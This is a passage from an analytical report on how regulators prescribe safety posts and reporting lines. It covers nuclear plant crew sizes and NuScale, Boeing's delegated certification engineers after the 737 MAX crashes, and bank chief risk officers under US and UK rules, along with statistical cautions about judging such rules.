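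Waterford's amendment deleted the charts but kept numbers like these, along with even more detailed ones. The plant had to have a fire brigade of at least five, not counting the shift supervisor, the shift technical advisor or anyone else needed for a safe shutdown. The brigade could fall below five for up to two hours if someone was unexpectedly absent, provided the plant acted at once to find a replacement. Overtime rules limited staff to 16 hours of work in any 24, 24 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, with at least eight hours off between shifts.

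The required crew sizes had advantages that the charts lacked. A reactor needs roughly the same number of people to watch it however the company is organised, so a reorganisation at headquarters doesn't make the number obsolete. An inspector can count the people in a control room in a minute. The rule also guards against cutting operators to save money, which is tempting because an extra operator has little to do on most nights. If a plant needs five crews to cover nights, leave and training, cutting one operator from each would save five salaries a year, and the company would probably see no harm until an emergency.

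### NuScale's twelve reactors and one control room

The staffing numbers in section 50.54(m) are based on large reactors that need attention from people. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors and a single control room. The section's table stops at three reactors, and an accompanying rule requires someone at the controls of each reactor that contains fuel. A plant with all twelve reactors fuelled would therefore have needed at least twelve operators on every shift.

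NuScale instead proposed six licensed operators, three of them senior, for twelve reactors. The old rule based crew size on the number of reactors, and NuScale's crew was small on that basis, with half an operator per reactor against four for a single conventional reactor. But it would have had more operators for its output than a conventional plant. Each NuScale reactor in that design produces about 50 megawatts of electricity, and all twelve together about 600, so there would have been one licensed operator for every 100 megawatts. A conventional reactor of 1,000 megawatts with a crew of four has one for every 250.

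Companies that want different staffing numbers can apply to the NRC, whose reviewers use a guide called NUREG-1791. Under this guide, the applicant starts with the tasks the plant must perform in normal operation and in emergencies. It then sets out which tasks it leaves to people, how it groups them into jobs, and how many people the jobs require. Finally, it must show that the crew can do the work.

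NuScale argued that its reactors would shut down and cool themselves without operator action in the accidents the plant had to be designed for. It also tested crews in a control-room simulator on demanding events that affected several reactors at once. It measured whether they completed the necessary tasks in time, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood the state of the plant.

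The NRC accepted the case. When it certified the design in January 2023, it replaced the requirements of section 50.54(m) with staffing rules specific to NuScale, which bind any company that applies to build a plant to that design. The NRC now suggests the same route to other designers, who can propose their own staffing table with evidence to support it. In 2021 the NRC's staff had also approved a separate NuScale plan that went further, allowing a crew of three with no shift technical advisor, a post the NRC created after Three Mile Island.

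This evidence is much better than anything the NRC offered for removing the charts, because somebody tested the new arrangement before adopting it. However, NuScale ran the tests itself, with NRC review, and a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong. No plant of this design has operated, so nobody knows how the crew would manage after months of quiet shifts. Simulators can also test only accidents that people have thought of.

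Simulator tests would be harder to apply to a reporting line. A company can test in an afternoon whether six operators keep twelve reactors safe, but it cannot easily simulate a quality assurance manager learning over three years which objections their boss dislikes. Such tests therefore support flexibility about crew sizes much more than flexibility about independence.

### Part 53 and staffing plans

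NuScale needed special treatment because the general rule was about older reactors. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write optional licensing rules for advanced reactors of any technology, as the NRC explained when it proposed them. These rules, known as Part 53, were in the federal regulations by May 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

The version of Part 53 that the NRC published for comment in October 2024 had no general table of crew sizes. Each applicant would write a staffing plan with its own numbers, posts and qualifications, and support it with an analysis of what people must do to keep the plant safe. Once the NRC approved the plan, the company would have to follow it. NuScale had used this procedure to avoid the general rule, and Part 53 would make it the normal one.

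The proposal treated engineering knowledge the same way. The plan would have to explain how operators could get help from an engineer in situations their procedures and training did not cover, but the engineer would not have to be a shift technical advisor or even be at the plant. For reactors that stay safe without human action, the company could train and examine its own operators under a general licence, instead of having the NRC license each one.

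Under the proposed Part 53, the applicant, not the regulator, would choose the crew sizes. But an approved plan would bind the company that wrote it, so the numbers could end up as fixed as the old ones. A company with several designs might also have a different crew size at each plant, and an inspector would have to learn them all.

A company with an unusual reactor could quickly recover the cost of the analysis behind a staffing plan, since it pays operators' salaries every year for decades. A company with an ordinary large reactor would probably find it cheaper to use the old table and employ the four people, which it can do because Part 53 is optional.

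### Which prescriptions lasted

In the American record, how quickly a rule went out of date depended on how often what it described changed. The record does not support a general claim that detailed prescriptions age faster than loose ones. The organisation charts and the crew sizes were both level 6 rules, but utilities began dropping the charts in 1988, while the crew sizes still bind conventional reactors. Companies reorganise every few years, whereas the job of watching a large reactor has changed slowly. The crew sizes started to look out of date only when NuScale changed the reactor design.

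Requirements for individual posts lasted when the post carried a clear responsibility or a testable qualification. Plants still need licensed operators, a manager who runs the unit and an executive responsible for nuclear safety. The shift technical advisor survived more as a qualification than as a job. Requirements for reporting lines were the least likely to last. The NRC replaced most of them with a requirement for independence, and it let utilities move the safety engineering group's reporting line from the licence to a plan that was easier to change.

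A rule can also last because it is hard to repeal. Utilities could drop their charts one plant at a time, through a quick licence amendment based on a model text. To lower the crew sizes at every plant, the NRC would have had to rewrite a regulation and defend the change to a public that remembered Three Mile Island. The survival of section 50.54(m) therefore shows that the crew sizes were tolerable, but not that two senior operators and two operators was the best possible crew. The rule may soon face a harder test, because the NRC has begun a review of all its regulations.

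None of these NRC documents measures whether removing the charts, or moving the safety engineering group, affected reactor safety. A before-and-after comparison would have had little chance of detecting an effect anyway. If serious events happened once in 500 reactor-years while the charts were in force, and removing them doubled the rate, a hundred reactors would have averaged two events in the decade before the change and four in the decade after. But even if the rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a one in seven chance of four or more events in a decade.

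Comparing plants would not have helped much either, because they dropped their charts at around the same time. Shearon Harris did so in January 1988 and Waterford in July. The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio applied to do the same in April 1988 (NRC 2020). Inspectors found severe corrosion there in 2002, but fourteen years is far too long a gap to blame a missing chart. The best evidence that the old charts did little for safety is still the opinion of the officials who had spent years approving changes to them.

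## Aviation: whether separate reporting lines withstand commercial pressure

American law requires airlines to have specific safety posts. For aircraft manufacturers, it has relied more on protecting the company engineers who check designs on the regulator's behalf. After two crashes, Boeing changed who those engineers reported to, and outside experts later examined whether the pressure on them had eased. This is one of the few cases where someone has looked at the same firm before and after such a change.

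### Five posts, or their equivalent

Section 119.65 of Title 14 requires airlines to have a Director of Safety and four other managers, but it also allows "equivalent positions" and lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve fewer or different posts. According to the eCFR, an airline's operations specifications, which set the terms on which it may fly, list the titles of whichever posts it has. An approved alternative therefore binds the airline much as the standard list would.

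Requiring a post also means deciding how long it may stay empty. In 2012 the FAA told its inspectors that neither the regulations nor its guidance had set a limit. Its *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012) said a vacancy should last only as long as the airline reasonably needed to fill it, which in practice meant 10 to 60 days. An airline could promote a qualified employee, ask the FAA to accept someone with different but comparable experience, or ask to operate without the post. On that reading, an airline could acceptably fly for two months without a Director of Safety.

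### A safety function that became a post

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, first asked for safety officers at small airlines in 1972. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that it would give the role to the director of operations, the manager responsible for keeping flights running. In 1979 the FAA decided that its existing requirements for managers made a separate safety officer unnecessary, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (2000).

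The NTSB returned to the subject after 14 fatal commuter airline accidents killed 56 people between December 1991 and January 1994. Its staff interviewed managers, pilots, flight attendants and mechanics at 21 of these airlines. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) reports that only five had an independent safety function. Pilots were most likely to take safety concerns to the chief pilot or the director of operations, who also ran the flight department. The NTSB thought a safety officer would be most effective outside the daily management of flights.

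In recommendation A-94-201, the NTSB asked the FAA to require every airline to establish a "safety function" along the lines of an existing FAA guide to internal evaluation. That guide recommended independence and direct access to top management, so the NTSB was asking for a function with organisational properties (level 3). In December 1995 the FAA instead required a named post (level 4).

The FAA set qualifications for the other four posts but no specific ones for the Director of Safety, partly because it was in a hurry. Gary Davis, an FAA official, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the agency had to add the post quickly to a large package of new rules and feared that too many requirements would cause it to fail. The agency had no time to work out what the job should involve, so it listed only the title.

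In July 1996 the NTSB complained that most airlines had filled the safety post but that its functions and responsibilities varied widely. It asked the FAA to regulate the safety department's qualifications, independence and functions. The FAA declined to write more rules because airlines differed too much in size and type of operation, and the NTSB classed its response as unacceptable.

In 1998 the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked its representatives at 37 airlines about the post of Director of Safety. Three said it was vacant, and only 19 said their airline had an effective safety structure. At least 15 airlines therefore had a director but not, in the union's view, an effective structure. The union did not ask managers, and it was campaigning for stricter rules at the time, so the count of vacancies is more reliable than the count of effective structures. The union said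 that larger airlines tended to have the director report to the chief executive, while smaller ones tended to take the post less seriously.

The airlines' trade body agreed that a senior safety executive should report to the chief executive, but opposed a uniform rule on how to arrange this. Al Prest, its director of operations, wanted the FAA to set an objective and let each airline explain how it would meet it. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, warned that when airlines called safety everyone's responsibility, that was "simply another way of saying" it was no one's. Both positions are compatible with the mixed approach.

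In November 1999, nearly 27 years after the NTSB's first request, the FAA issued *14 CFR Part 121 and 135 Air Carrier Safety Departments, Programs*. This guidance said that the Director of Safety should, as far as possible, be separate from other departments and report directly to the chief executive. Inspectors had to tell airlines about the guidance, but airlines could decide whether to follow it.

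### The concession to small airlines

Some airlines told the FAA that they could not afford a full-time director. Metro International Airways said the requirement would burden companies with 10 to 15 employees, or one or two aircraft. The FAA accepted that in a small operation an existing manager might take on the job. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, by 1997 FAA guidance let a small airline combine the roles only with approval from headquarters, and did not allow one person to serve several airlines at once.

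The concession saves a salary but can bring back the conflict the post was meant to remove. If the director of operations is also the Director of Safety, the person who must ground an aircraft also has to find a replacement by six in the morning. Inter Island, another airline that commented on the rule, suggested appointing a pilot with at least six months' experience and barring the chief pilot and the director of operations from the role. That would have kept some independence at little expense, though a line pilot would have had less authority and would still have worked for the managers they were checking. The FAA's wording referred only to "a current manager".

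Of the 90 airlines in this class in January 2012, a third had ten aircraft or fewer, and a tenth had more than 270. A regulator could hardly have written one organisation chart to suit them all. But an airline with three aircraft has as much need as a large one for a safety officer who can disagree with the director of operations.

### An accountable executive

In 2015 the FAA added a rule, known as Part 5, that requires airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging their risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Airlines must also audit their operations, investigate incidents and let employees report hazards in confidence. These requirements specify functions (level 2), and each airline may scale the system to its operations.

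Part 5 also requires an accountable executive, who is identified by their power within the company, whatever their title. According to the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, this person must have final authority over the operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. A Director of Safety who wants five more inspectors can ask this executive, who has the authority to hire them.

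The FAA originally proposed a single management representative to run the safety management system day to day. Airlines objected, and the final rule let them appoint "sufficient" managers instead, because the FAA thought prescribing one method might stifle innovation (*Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, 2015). Those managers must report regularly to the accountable executive and be independent enough to reach that person directly. ISO 9001 dropped its management representative in the same year, but the FAA still required a single accountable executive.

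Airline trade bodies wanted safety managers, not the accountable executive, to be responsible for implementing the safety management system. The FAA refused because it wanted top management closely involved. The rule prevents a chief executive from treating safety as another department's business, but it also leaves one person answerable for both profit and safety. An executive whose bonus depends mostly on profit has the same divided incentives as the worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Part 5 makes it harder for the executive to deny responsibility for safety, but it does not require the executive's pay to reflect that responsibility.

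The evidence that the rule would save lives was thin when the FAA adopted it. The agency identified 123 accidents over ten years whose causes a safety management system could have mitigated, after counting 172 before it considered public comments. But it is much easier to decide after an accident that better procedures would have caught its cause than to catch it beforehand. The FAA estimated costs of $135 million over ten years and benefits of $105 million to $242 million, both discounted to present values. The net result ranges from a loss of $30 million to a gain of $107 million, before counting whatever airlines would spend on fixing the hazards they found.

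The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended Part 5 to companies that both design and build aircraft, and to charter and air-tour operators. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in 2020. The FAA argued that these companies could best prevent accidents because they were closest to the hazards and knew most about their products. A manufacturer had to submit an implementation plan by November 2024 and must have the full system running by 28 May 2027.

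### Company engineers who act for the regulator

Manufacturers already had a different arrangement for checking their designs. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company's own employees perform some of the regulator's work. For a new airliner, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company applies for the authorisation and writes a procedures manual, which the FAA must approve.
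2. It selects employees to form a unit that will act for the FAA. Under the 2020 reform law, the FAA must also approve new members.
3. The company proposes how it will show that the design meets each safety requirement. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
4. The company's designers carry out the tests and analyses. A unit member reviews the results and decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies.
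5. The FAA supervises the unit, makes the findings it kept for itself, and issues the certificate for the new design.

Unit members stay on the company's payroll, and company managers appraise them. In the FAA's older system, the agency appointed individual company engineers and dealt with them more directly. The newer system puts the company between the regulator and the engineer, which saves the FAA work but makes it harder for officials to learn of doubts that a manager would prefer to settle internally.

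The regulation on delegation protects the unit by setting requirements for how the company is organised. The company must give the unit's members enough authority to do their work and ensure that no conflicting duties or "other interference" affect that work. It must also have at least one qualified administrator for the unit. The regulation has no rule on who should write a member's appraisal.

In Europe, by contrast, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves a manufacturer as a design organisation, whose engineers act for the company rather than for the agency. European rules require someone to check each demonstration of compliance independently before the company declares to the agency that the design complies. Under the agency's guidance, that person must not have produced the material being checked, but may work alongside those who did.

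| | US delegated unit | European design organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checker | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| For whom the checker acts | The FAA | The manufacturer |
| What independence means | No conflicting duties or interference | The checker did not produce the material |
| Who certifies a new airliner | The FAA | The European agency |

The independence that European rules require is easier to verify, since an inspector can compare two signatures. But it offers little protection if the author and the checker both work for a manager with a deadline. The rules also require a separate part of the company to monitor whether the whole system works, which helps if the monitors are free to criticise. The American rule addresses pressure directly but is much harder to enforce. Comparing the records of Boeing and Airbus wouldn't settle which approach is better, because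 the companies differ in much more than these rules, and each regulator relies partly on the other's work when it accepts a foreign aircraft.

### Boeing before 2019

Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. At the time, most Boeing engineers reported first to managers in the business, who were responsible for cost and schedule, and second to the chief engineer.

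The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation regulators, examined the certification in October 2019 and found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members, which it attributed partly to conflicting priorities. The following year, the House transportation committee published the results of a survey Boeing had run in November 2016, about two years before the first crash. Among the unit members who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

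In August 2020, the FAA made a more specific allegation about structure. It said that between November 2017 and July 2019, Boeing employees doing work for the FAA had reported to managers outside the approved unit, who could put pressure on them. It proposed fines of about $1.25 million for this and a later case of alleged interference. If the allegation was right, Boeing had broken an existing rule requiring independence, and for well over a year the FAA had failed to make the company follow it.

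None of this proves that pressure on a unit member caused the crashes. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without ensuring that everyone assessing it understood the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. Even a reviewer with a secure job can't object to something that colleagues have hidden, so reviewers would have needed full information as well as protection.

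### The new reporting lines and the new law

In September 2019 Boeing announced a permanent aerospace safety committee of its board and said that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. A new safety organisation would oversee the units that acted for the FAA, and its head would report to both the chief engineer and the board committee. The Columbia investigators had similarly wanted technical authority separated from programme managers, but they had also wanted it funded separately.

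Under the new reporting line, engineers were further from the managers of particular aircraft programmes, but they still ultimately reported to a chief executive responsible for deliveries. The board committee gave safety staff a second way to report upwards. No law required either change, so a later board could undo both.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act required manufacturers to have safety management systems and required FAA approval of unit members. It also prohibited company supervisors from interfering with members' work, provided for penalties, and gave members FAA safety advisers to whom they could take concerns. It did not change Boeing's organisation chart.

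The Act also called for an independent review of delegation at manufacturers of large airliners. The U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447* gave the FAA 30 days to convene the review panel, but the agency did not name its members until January 2023. A 2024 law set a deadline for existing unit members to complete ethics training. This training may help members recognise improper pressure, but it does little to stop managers from applying it.

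### What the expert panel found in 2024

Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) says the panel examined every holder of a delegation for designing and building large commercial aircraft, including Boeing. At Boeing, the panel reviewed documents and conducted interviews, meetings and surveys at six locations. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. Aviation News reports that the panel called the way Boeing put its safety culture into practice "inadequate and confusing".

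Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) found that Boeing had restructured the management of its delegated unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation and signalled to staff that the unit's members were independent. But it also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which influence who loses work when the company cuts back, and that this affected members' ability to do their job.

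The finding shows how a reporting line can change while the sanctions behind it stay much the same. Suppose a unit member now reports to a sympathetic manager, but a committee that includes production managers sets the annual pay rise. The member no longer has to argue with a production manager every day but still has a financial reason not to displease one. A licence that prescribed only the new reporting line would not address this pressure, but one that barred anyone with a delivery target from influencing unit members' pay, ranking or dismissal would.

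The panel also found too little attention to human factors (how pilots and other people interact with the aircraft) and too little pilot input into design and operation. Better protection for existing reviewers would not by itself correct either problem, because a firm can have independent reviewers and still lack people with the relevant expertise.

The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA promised to track each one to completion, but completion is an imperfect measure because Boeing could rewrite a procedure on time without changing how a manager treats someone who delays a delivery.

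### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The expert panel had already begun its review before the accident, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024).

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug to allow a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts. Inspectors had no record that anyone had opened it. In 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA's oversight of the company.

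The accident is weak evidence against the engineering reforms of 2019. The new reporting line was for engineers, but the door plug failure began with factory work missing from the company's records. An engineer with a direct line to the board would have had no particular reason to know about it. The accident is stronger evidence against relying on one reporting line to protect the whole company. Boeing had also already adopted the required kind of safety management system voluntarily, and that system did not find this hazard in time.

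The FAA responded by barring Boeing from expanding 737 MAX output and giving it 90 days to produce a plan for its quality problems, according to Aviación al Día. The production limit took effect faster than any change to a reporting line could have. It also gave Boeing a commercial reason to improve its quality, since the company could not increase output until the FAA was satisfied.

In 2025 the FAA relaxed some of its controls on Boeing. It renewed the company's delegation for three years from June. In September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Alternating weeks let FAA inspectors compare their findings with those of the company's unit on similar aircraft. In October the FAA allowed monthly 737 production to rise from 38 to 42.

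But the FAA had also proposed fines of $3.1 million that September for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The law and the new structure were supposed to prevent this kind of pressure. The allegation concerns one case, so it isn't evidence of how common such pressure was, and the member had at least identified the problem.

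Boeing therefore entered 2026 with its delegation renewed and part of its certifying work restored, but the deadline for its mandatory safety management system was still more than a year away. The FAA's *Implementation Plan Approval, Verification, and Evaluation of Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires agency staff to review a manufacturer's plan, verify that it has developed the system and later evaluate how the system operates. Only the evaluation can reveal much about whether managers listen to safety concerns.

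### Reading the before and after

Between the 2016 survey and the 2024 panel, Boeing changed its reporting lines, its board committees and its chief executive. Congress banned interference, the FAA took back some delegated work, and the MAX was grounded in the United States for about 20 months. The pandemic also led Boeing to cut thousands of jobs, which may have made staff more anxious about their furlough ranking. Any improvement could have come from one or several of these changes, and some may have worked against each other.

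Even if the MAX had no further accidents, that would be very little evidence that changing who appraises its engineers had worked, because Boeing also rewrote the software involved in the two crashes. The panel's finding on retaliation is better evidence because it directly concerns whether reviewers can be punished. It supports the claim that moving a reporting line can remove some opportunities for retaliation, and it shows that others remained after the move, but it doesn't measure how much safer the aircraft became.

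The surveys on record from before and after don't provide such an estimate, because their questions and samples differed. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% perceived potential undue pressure. In 2021 the FAA reported that 35% of a small sample of Boeing unit members described pressure or similar problems. Even with identical questions, a 35% result from a random sample of 30 people would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so the small fall could easily be chance.

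Pay records could provide a better test. Suppose a company has 1,000 reviewers, 100 of whom object to a release in a given year, and individual pay rises typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points around the average. A regulator could detect a gap of roughly 0.3 points between the objectors' average rise and their colleagues'. With 20 reviewers and two objectors, the gap would have to exceed 2 points to stand out from ordinary variation. The regulator would still need to be careful, because objectors may differ from their colleagues in experience or job. But at a company of Boeing's size, a regulator with access to the payroll could find a pattern of retaliation that no individual reviewer could prove.

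## Banking: whether a mandatory risk officer makes firms safer

Banks publish quarterly accounts and listed banks' shares trade daily, so researchers can compare the risks that differently organised banks take far better than they can for reactors or airliners. Banking law also offers two contrasting designs. American rules fix the chief risk officer's post and reporting line, while British rules make a bank name the person responsible for each important task and leave it more choice about structure.

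### The American rule for large banks

In response to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had the Federal Reserve write stricter rules for large banks. *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. The board must have a committee that deals only with risk, meets at least quarterly and keeps full records of its decisions. One member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee's chair must be an independent director and can't have worked for the company in the past three years.

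The company must also appoint a chief risk officer with the same kind of experience. This officer oversees company-wide risk limits, monitors compliance with them, and tests the company's controls. The officer must report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, this reporting requirement also applies at holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

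An officer who reports to the chief executive is more likely to be included when the bank plans a new business, and one who reports to the committee can take concerns there even if the chief executive objects. But the officer still answers to the chief executive and sees them every day, while the committee may meet only four times a year.

The rule also requires the officer's pay to be consistent with "an objective assessment of the risks". This pay requirement is a level 3 property attached to a level 5 reporting line. The rule does not specify who may dismiss the officer or how long the post may stay vacant, and it gives the officer no express power to stop a transaction.

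### The Comptroller's guidelines and their shrinking reach

Some of these protections appear in a separate set of guidelines, the 2014 "heightened standards" from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The standards apply to the bank itself, not its parent. They require a written framework for governing risk, built on a version of the Three Lines Model. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of the head of risk, and no front-line executive may oversee the risk staff.

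Most of the banks that follow these standards may soon be exempt. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, though it could still apply the standards to smaller banks with complex or unusually risky operations. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports that the number of covered organisations would fall from 31 to five. American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks* gives a fall from 38 banks to eight, perhaps because some organisations own more than one bank. The comment period closed in March 2026, and the OCC does not appear to have issued a final rule.

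The OCC's reasons resemble the arguments for specifying only functions. It objected to the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own standards and asked whether banks should have more freedom to decide which unit performs which role. A law firm that welcomed the change also complained, in Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, that the OCC could interpret the standards almost however it chose. A rule can be detailed about departments and still vague about what counts as good risk management, so a bank may lose freedom without gaining much certainty.

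The OCC still expects the banks it releases to manage risk well, and the Federal Reserve's rule may still apply to their parent companies. But that rule may change too. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said its board would consider raising its fixed thresholds later in the year to account for inflation and economic growth, then updating them every five years. She gave no new figures, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). She also described a plan to stop a bank's management rating from determining its overall rating by itself.

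A further change limits how examiners can enforce either kind of rule. From 2 November 2026, examiners at the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can formally require a bank to correct a poor practice only if the practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm or has already done so. They can record anything less serious as an "observation", which the bank need not act on or show to its board, as National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) explains.

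Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) points out, however, that examiners can demand correction of any violation of banking law without showing that it is material. If a bank's risk officer has become too friendly with the traders, the examiner must argue that this could lead to serious losses, which is hard while the bank is profitable. But if a binding rule requires the bank to have a risk officer and it leaves the post vacant, the examiner only has to show the vacancy. A regulator that must prove likely harm before acting on weak management therefore has more reason to put the essential protections in precise rules.

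### Britain's named senior managers

After the crisis, British regulators complained instead that it was very hard to hold anyone at the top of a failed bank responsible, because decisions had passed through committees and executives could say they hadn't known. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described an "accountability firewall" between senior bankers and the misconduct beneath them. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, was the main response.

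A bank under the regime works through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies everyone who performs a senior management function, such as chief executive, head of finance or, if it has one, chief risk officer. The regulators must approve each person before they start.
2. It takes the regulators' list of prescribed responsibilities and gives each to a suitable senior manager.
3. It writes a statement for each manager of what that person is responsible for.
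4. It draws up a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements and reporting lines fit together and should leave no gaps.

If the bank then breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager, but they have to show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament abandoned that requirement in 2016.

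One of the prescribed responsibilities is to safeguard the independence of the risk function and oversee its performance. This meets the mixed approach's need for someone other than the reviewer to be accountable for the reviewer's independence. But the regime also dictates some of a bank's structure, since a bank must have a chief executive, a finance chief and a chair. Other British rules require large banks to have risk committees and independent risk functions. A bank has the most freedom in how it divides the work beneath those people.

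The failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank, shows how a regulator can hold a manager to a responsibility that the bank assigned to him in advance. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many of them lost access to their money, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. But that fine came five years after the failure, and such cases have been rare. Their rarity could mean that the threat of a fine deters managers, or that regulators are not enforcing the rules.

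The Prudential Regulation Authority published its own evaluation of the regime in December 2020, and around 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, though, and the survey didn't measure losses or misconduct. The complaints were mostly about delay and paperwork, especially the wait for approvals. A bank can cover an unexpected absence for 12 weeks without approval, but that often wasn't long enough to recruit a replacement and get them approved.

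In July 2025 the Treasury and the two financial regulators proposed cutting the regime's burden, with the stated aim of halving it. Banks would have 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, instead of 12 weeks to obtain it. The Treasury also wanted fewer roles to need approval in advance, and to remove from statute the separate scheme under which firms certify less senior staff. The proposals kept the named managers and their individual duties. Most of the savings would come from loosening the checks that regulators make before anyone starts work, which are also their best chance to stop a poor appointment.

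### Two studies of banks in the crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (*Journal of Finance*, 2013), is the best-known statistical study of whether a strong risk officer makes a bank safer. It covers about 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010 and scores each on the strength of its risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among its best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its risk committee met often and included an independent director with financial experience.

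The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored well before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a high score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The score usefully measures the officer's standing as well as the title. Pay is a sensible clue to standing, since a risk officer who earns a tenth of what the head of trading earns probably loses most arguments between them. But a combined score can't show which component matters, and a regulator has to know that before writing a rule. The worst 5% of trading days are also only about 13 days a year, and most of them occur at banks that survive.

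*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (*Journal of Banking & Finance*, 2012), examines whether it matters whom a bank's chief risk officer reports to. In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly higher share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, didn't help and sometimes went with worse results.

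This study is the closest any of these industries has to a direct statistical test of a reporting line, but it has serious limits. It covered a single crisis and had details of risk officers for only a minority of its banks. It measured how banks did for their shareholders, and a bank can do well for them while leaving large risks with the taxpayer. The American rule requires risk officers to report to both the committee and the chief executive, so a study that compared reporting to one with reporting to the other doesn't quite test that rule.

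### Careful banks choose careful officers

Both studies mostly observed banks that had chosen their own arrangements. A careful board is more likely both to hire a strong risk officer and to turn down a bad loan, whoever the officer is. Banks with strong risk officers would then have better results even if the officers had no effect.

Suppose there are 100 banks, half of them careful and half reckless. Each careful bank has a 2% chance of failing in a crisis, and each reckless bank has a 10% chance. Having a strong risk officer doesn't change a bank's chance of failing, but 80% of careful banks have one and only 20% of reckless banks do.

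| | Careful banks | Reckless banks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| No strong risk officer | 10 | 40 | 4.2 | 8.4% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that a strong officer more than halves the risk of failure. But if the government made every bank hire one, the expected number of failures would still be six.

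Selection can also make risk officers look less effective than they are. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer because it needs one, and its riskier business would then obscure the officer's benefit. A mandate could also do more good than the correlation suggests, since reckless banks have the most to fix. Nobody can tell from the correlation alone which of these explanations is right.

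Ellul and Yerramilli knew about the problem and compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in culture but not of changes in culture. After a scare, a board may hire a risk officer and sell the bank's worst assets in the same year, and the officer will then appear responsible for any reduction in risk that came from the sale.

### Banks that had no choice

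Banks that the law forced to change provide a better test. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. (A 2018 law raised the threshold for the committee.) Some banks already had both and some had to create them.

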